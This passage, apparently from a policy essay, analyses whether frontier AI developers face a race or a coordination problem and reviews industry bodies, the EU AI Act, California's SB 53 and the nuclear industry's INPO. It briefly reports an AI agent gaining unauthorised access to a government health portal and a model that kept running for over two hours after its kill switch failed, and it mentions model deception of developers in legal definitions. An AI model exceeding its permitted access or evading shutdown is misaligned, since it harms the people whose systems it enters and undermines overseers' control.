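Undercutting was very profitable. In a nine-round race, each player would earn 59 points if both always chose Safe. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize if the other didn't react, and even at the highest risk this would raise the undercutting player's expected earnings to about 99 points. The experiment therefore shows how people behave in a race, but it doesn't show whether AI developers are in one.

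Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players often chose Unsafe at every level of risk.

The other player's previous choice mattered more. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just chosen Unsafe as if they had chosen Safe. After both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for a player who was a step ahead, though this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices. This analysis was exploratory. Each choice also depended on the whole history of the race, so the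 findings don't establish that one player's move caused the next.

The pattern still suggests that sharing information about safety effort carries a risk. These players could see everything their rival did, and one player's carelessness seems to have made the other more careless. Seeing a rival take care may also have encouraged care, even though the game heavily rewarded undercutting. Sharing information might therefore help developers that start out careful and harm those that don't. Companies may behave differently from individuals playing for points, though, and a player's Unsafe choices endangered only that player's earnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt every developer.

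### Telling the two games apart

Some of the most visible evidence fits both games. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support for Amodei's call for a slower pace. Developers in a weakest-link game would support a joint slowdown because they all gain from it. Developers in a race would support one too, because each would like the others to slow down and might accept a limit on itself in return. Low safety effort also fits both games, because it can result from doubt that the others will make an effort or from a wish to overtake them.

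It would be more informative to see what developers do once the doubt is gone.

| Observation | Weakest-link game | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors confirm that all the others are testing for seven months | A developer that was testing for less raises its effort | It keeps its effort low and releases first |
| A developer delays a release for safety reasons | It pays for the delay but loses few customers | Customers move to its competitors and stay there |
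| One developer has a serious accident | Its competitors also lose customers or face new restrictions | Its competitors gain customers |
| Developers have agreed on a standard, but nobody can check | They mostly keep to it | They evade it in secret |

The first observation is the most direct test, but it needs reliable reports about every developer. Delayed releases are easier to study. An economist could compare a company's sales before and after a delay with those of a competitor that released on time, to see whether any difference lasted. If customers returned within a few months, b would be small. Similarly, other developers' sales and treatment by regulators after the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face should show whether those developers shared the damage.

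In February, Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on having a significant lead. This is some evidence of a race, because a lead would be irrelevant if only the minimum effort counted. The company evidently thinks that being ahead matters, either for its revenue or for its influence over how others develop AI.

Developers could also be in both games at once. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its developer loses customers to competitors, but releasing early may still be worth the risk. If an AI system helps somebody sabotage a power grid, however, the government may restrict every developer. The same company could therefore have good reason to match its competitors' tests for sabotage while racing them on everything else. A coordinator would be more likely to succeed if it asked developers to work on the dangers that threaten the whole industry.

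## What AI developers have set up so far

AI developers already share some information about dangers, and three of them are planning a body that could act as a coordinator. How much any such arrangement can raise safety effort depends on who must share what with whom, who recommends a level of effort, and who can make the others comply.

### What developers tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised shared technical tests and a public library of solutions. The Forum now lists information sharing as one of its three main tasks. In March 2025 all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, attempts to attack or misuse models, and capabilities that could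 cause large-scale harm.

This is useful whether the developers are in a weakest-link game or a race. If one company discovers a trick that gets its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the same trick may work on its competitors' chatbots, and they can block it with much less work than finding it themselves would have taken. But the agreement doesn't cover how long members will test their next systems, so it does little to change one developer's estimate of another's safety effort. It also allows members to share information but doesn't require it, so a member that finds an embarrassing flaw can keep quiet, and the others won't know whether it found anything.

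In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. To make the tests more revealing, each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

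Competitors have a reason to make each other look careless, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is easier to believe than its criticism of GPT-4o. Test results are also better evidence than an announcement because they show what a competitor's effort has achieved. But these results came when the models were already on sale, and neither company was required to repeat the tests. According to the law firm Fladgate's monthly news summary, *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing labs test one another's models before release. That would expose low effort in time to address it. However, five developers testing one another's models would need 20 evaluations, while an outside body would need only five.

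### What the law makes them report

The European Union's AI Act makes some reporting compulsory. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

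A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Competitors see little of this information, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and the code asks companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to reduce risk.

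California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more of the information public. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Competitors can read both, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

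Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies. This summary would be of little use to a developer that needs to judge each competitor separately.

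SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fladgate reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal, and that Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion in September. Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report a similar intrusion if nobody was hurt and the agent hadn't deceived the developer.

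The published frameworks are the part of SB 53 most like a compulsory exchange of plans. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so its announcement is no longer pure cheap talk. But it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the largest penalty is $1 million per violation. In the five-developer example, the company with unusually expensive testing would find seven months of testing worthwhile only if it faced a penalty of more than $30 million. The AI Act's fines are large enough, since they can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million.

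### When an authority acts on the reports

Reports that only a regulator sees can still raise safety effort if the regulator uses them. Suppose five developers doubt one another. Filing reports with the regulator won't reassure them by itself, but the regulator can check the reports and announce that all five have hired the staff and set aside the time for seven months of testing. Each developer then only has to judge whether the others will carry out the testing, and none has had to show its plans to a competitor.

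If the regulator announced that one unnamed developer was falling short, the other four would have good reason to cut their own testing. The regulator would do better to deal with that developer before announcing anything, which requires some power over the developer. A regulator that collects reports, sets a common standard and deals with developers that fall short has become a coordinator, and compulsory information sharing gives it the information it needs.

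The European Commission is already close to being a designated coordinator. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use these powers.

California may move the same way. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. If developers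 are in a race, this cap matters most because it would directly limit their speed.

These are only recommendations, but Newsom has signed two bills that would help put them into practice. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Companies would also need a reliable way to obey a shutdown order. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

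### The plan for an industry standards body

Some leading companies want a coordinator for the whole United States. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

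Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the body choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them hidden so developers couldn't train their models to pass. Industry would provide most of the money, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

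In the voluntary stage, the body would be a recommending leader with unusually good information. A review 30 days before release comes after a developer has decided how much to test, so the body can check the developer's effort instead of relying on a promise. But the review would come too late to give other developers much confidence while they were planning their own testing. To give them that confidence, the body would have to publish the standard well in advance and be known for enforcing it.

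Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, explains that FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the companies it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, and lets FINRA fine them or bar them from the business.

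As of 24 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google planned to create an AI standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei's September essay. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

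Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

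The authority would combine parts of both remedies. According to 李, it would write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this. The group was considering well-known candidates to lead the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and was considering METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser. It had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Developers outside the founding group might be more willing to follow the authority's leaders if they had a say in choosing them.

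Reports in early October conflicted over whether the authority had launched, and as of December a launch is still unconfirmed. The detailed accounts from late September describe a body with no settled membership or enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the authority could probably do little more than criticise or expel a member that ignored its standards. An expelled developer could carry on selling its models, whereas FINRA can put a broker out of business.

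### Two sets of promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for these measures. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

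The shared deadlines are useful because each company knows that the other five have accepted them. In February, competitors should be able to see who has hired an auditor. But the milestones don't set a common level of testing or require a company to tell the others what its auditor finds, so all six could meet the deadlines while making very different efforts. In Gan's model, audits of this kind lowered the risk of catastrophe, but much less than a common limit on speed did.

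A second agreement, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", puts more emphasis on sharing information. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed it. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and risks, allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The agreement doesn't make clear how these commitments would be enforced.

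### How the nuclear industry's coordinator got its influence

The nuclear industry shows that companies can create a coordinator and take it seriously. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident at one company's plant brought stricter regulation and public hostility to every company with a reactor. By the end of that year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, which also fairly describes players in a weakest-link game.

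All the American utilities with nuclear plants joined INPO. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including staff borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant and rate it against the industry's best practice. INPO also collects reports of faults and shares the lessons with all its members. It is therefore a coordinator that runs a compulsory information exchange.

INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from other utilities, their insurer and the federal regulator. It shared its plant ratings with the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the executives whose businesses that plant endangered. The utilities' joint insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses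 plants and can shut them down.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from the industry evidently worked much better once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

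American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission had also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The planned AI authority would lack most of what made INPO influential. It would have no regulator behind it and no insurer that charged careless members more, and some major developers would be outside it. The founders could ask insurers to consider its assessments, which wouldn't need a new law. Competition between developers would be harder to overcome. Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so they could admit faults to one another without losing sales. If an AI developer did the same, its rivals might use the admissions to win customers.

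### Who stands outside

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Who can enforce it | Major developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Members may tell one another | Nobody | xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers when it was signed |
| Joint evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic told each other and the public | Nobody | All others |
| EU AI Act | Developers tell the AI Office | The European Commission | Those that don't offer models in the EU; Meta is covered but rejected the code of practice |
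| SB 53 | Developers tell the public and the state | California's attorney general | Those below the revenue and computing thresholds, for most duties |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Meta and many open-model developers, at first |
| White House Accord | Auditors review each company's controls | Nobody | Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers |
| Paris call | Signatories disclose risks and give warnings | Unclear | Google and Meta |

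None of the voluntary arrangements includes all the leading American developers, let alone the Chinese ones. In a weakest-link game, where safety depends on the least careful developer, one careless outsider is enough to keep safety low.

Meta's absence would matter less if its models were too weak to cause a disaster. The plan for the Standards Authority seems to be based on that idea, since 李 reports that the authority's standards could apply to Meta later if Meta's models reach the threshold. The authority would therefore have to set the threshold by how much harm a model could do. A threshold based on general ability might miss a mediocre model that was unusually good at breaking into computers.

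Zuckerberg objects to coordination itself. According to Fladgate's summary, he thinks labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In a weakest-link game he would be partly right, but his argument gives a developer no new reason to expect the others to be careful. In a race, developers may have no such incentive.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Fladgate reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", meaning an effort by the companies to protect their position from new competitors.

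Much of the useful cooperation arguably needs no antitrust waiver. Courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards and joint research against any harm to competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and information about flaws in AI models is similar. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement without a special exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without one.

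Agreeing on how fast to develop is much riskier. If five competitors all promise to test for seven months, they have also agreed not to release anything sooner. A safety motive may not protect them. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous work, but in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Private companies can also sue for three times their losses, so a developer might stay out of an agreement even if it thought it would probably win in court.

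European competition law is a separate risk that an American waiver wouldn't remove. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The carmakers limited a kind of safety effort, while AI developers would be trying to increase theirs, but the case still gives competition authorities a reason to look closely when competitors meet to discuss technical standards.

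The legal risk depends partly on whether developers share information directly or go through a coordinator. A developer that sends its testing plan to its rivals also tells them roughly when it will release its next system, which could help them collude. An independent coordinator could collect the plans and publish only a common standard and whether every developer had met it. Developers would get most of the reassurance they need from an exchange while revealing less about their business.

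Government supervision could reduce the risk further. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a broker bring an antitrust case against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to him without a hearing. No public agency had the power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. These rulings concern securities law and wouldn't automatically protect AI developers, but they suggest that the Standards Authority gave up some legal protection along with federal oversight. The simplest solution would be a law that set the testing standard itself, since companies could follow it without agreeing on anything with their competitors.

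### Whether the leading firms would write rules to suit themselves

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as writing that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which suggests that he doesn't object to safety rules themselves.

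Companies have misused standards bodies before. In the early 1980s an American fire-safety association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies claimed to be worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic, but outsiders couldn't easily tell how much they were motivated by safety rather than sales.

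Leading AI developers could do something similar with less effort. They could require tests that only large companies can afford, or define "frontier model" to include their closest challengers' models. 李 reports fears that the Standards Authority could shut open-model developers out of setting standards. These developers have particular reason to worry because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring every company to be able to shut down its models might make their business impossible. That could be the rule's purpose or an unwelcome side effect of addressing a real danger.

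Hassabis's proposal includes several protections against rules designed to hurt competitors. Models below the frontier, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt, and the tests would be the same for open and closed models from any country. The board's independent experts and open-source representatives could also resist such rules. But these protections depend on details he leaves open, including how many seats the companies would have and who would choose the independent members. A startup would also lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

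Leading firms might instead write rules that are too weak. Stan notes that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. 李 quotes a person involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern without solving the problem. Founders who wanted to avoid extra testing could adopt a standard they already met.

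Such a standard could still be useful. Suppose the founders test for five months and a rival tests for two. A five-month standard would cost the founders nothing extra and the rival a lot, which looks like an attempt to keep competitors out, but it would also raise the minimum from two months to five. So an unequal burden isn't enough to show that a rule is self-serving. It is more informative to ask whether the extra three months catch dangerous faults, and whether the founders would accept the same rule if they were behind. An independent board could publish its evidence on the first question and help small developers pay for the testing. Cartwright and colleagues' results suggest similar help for a leader that takes a risk on behalf of the group.
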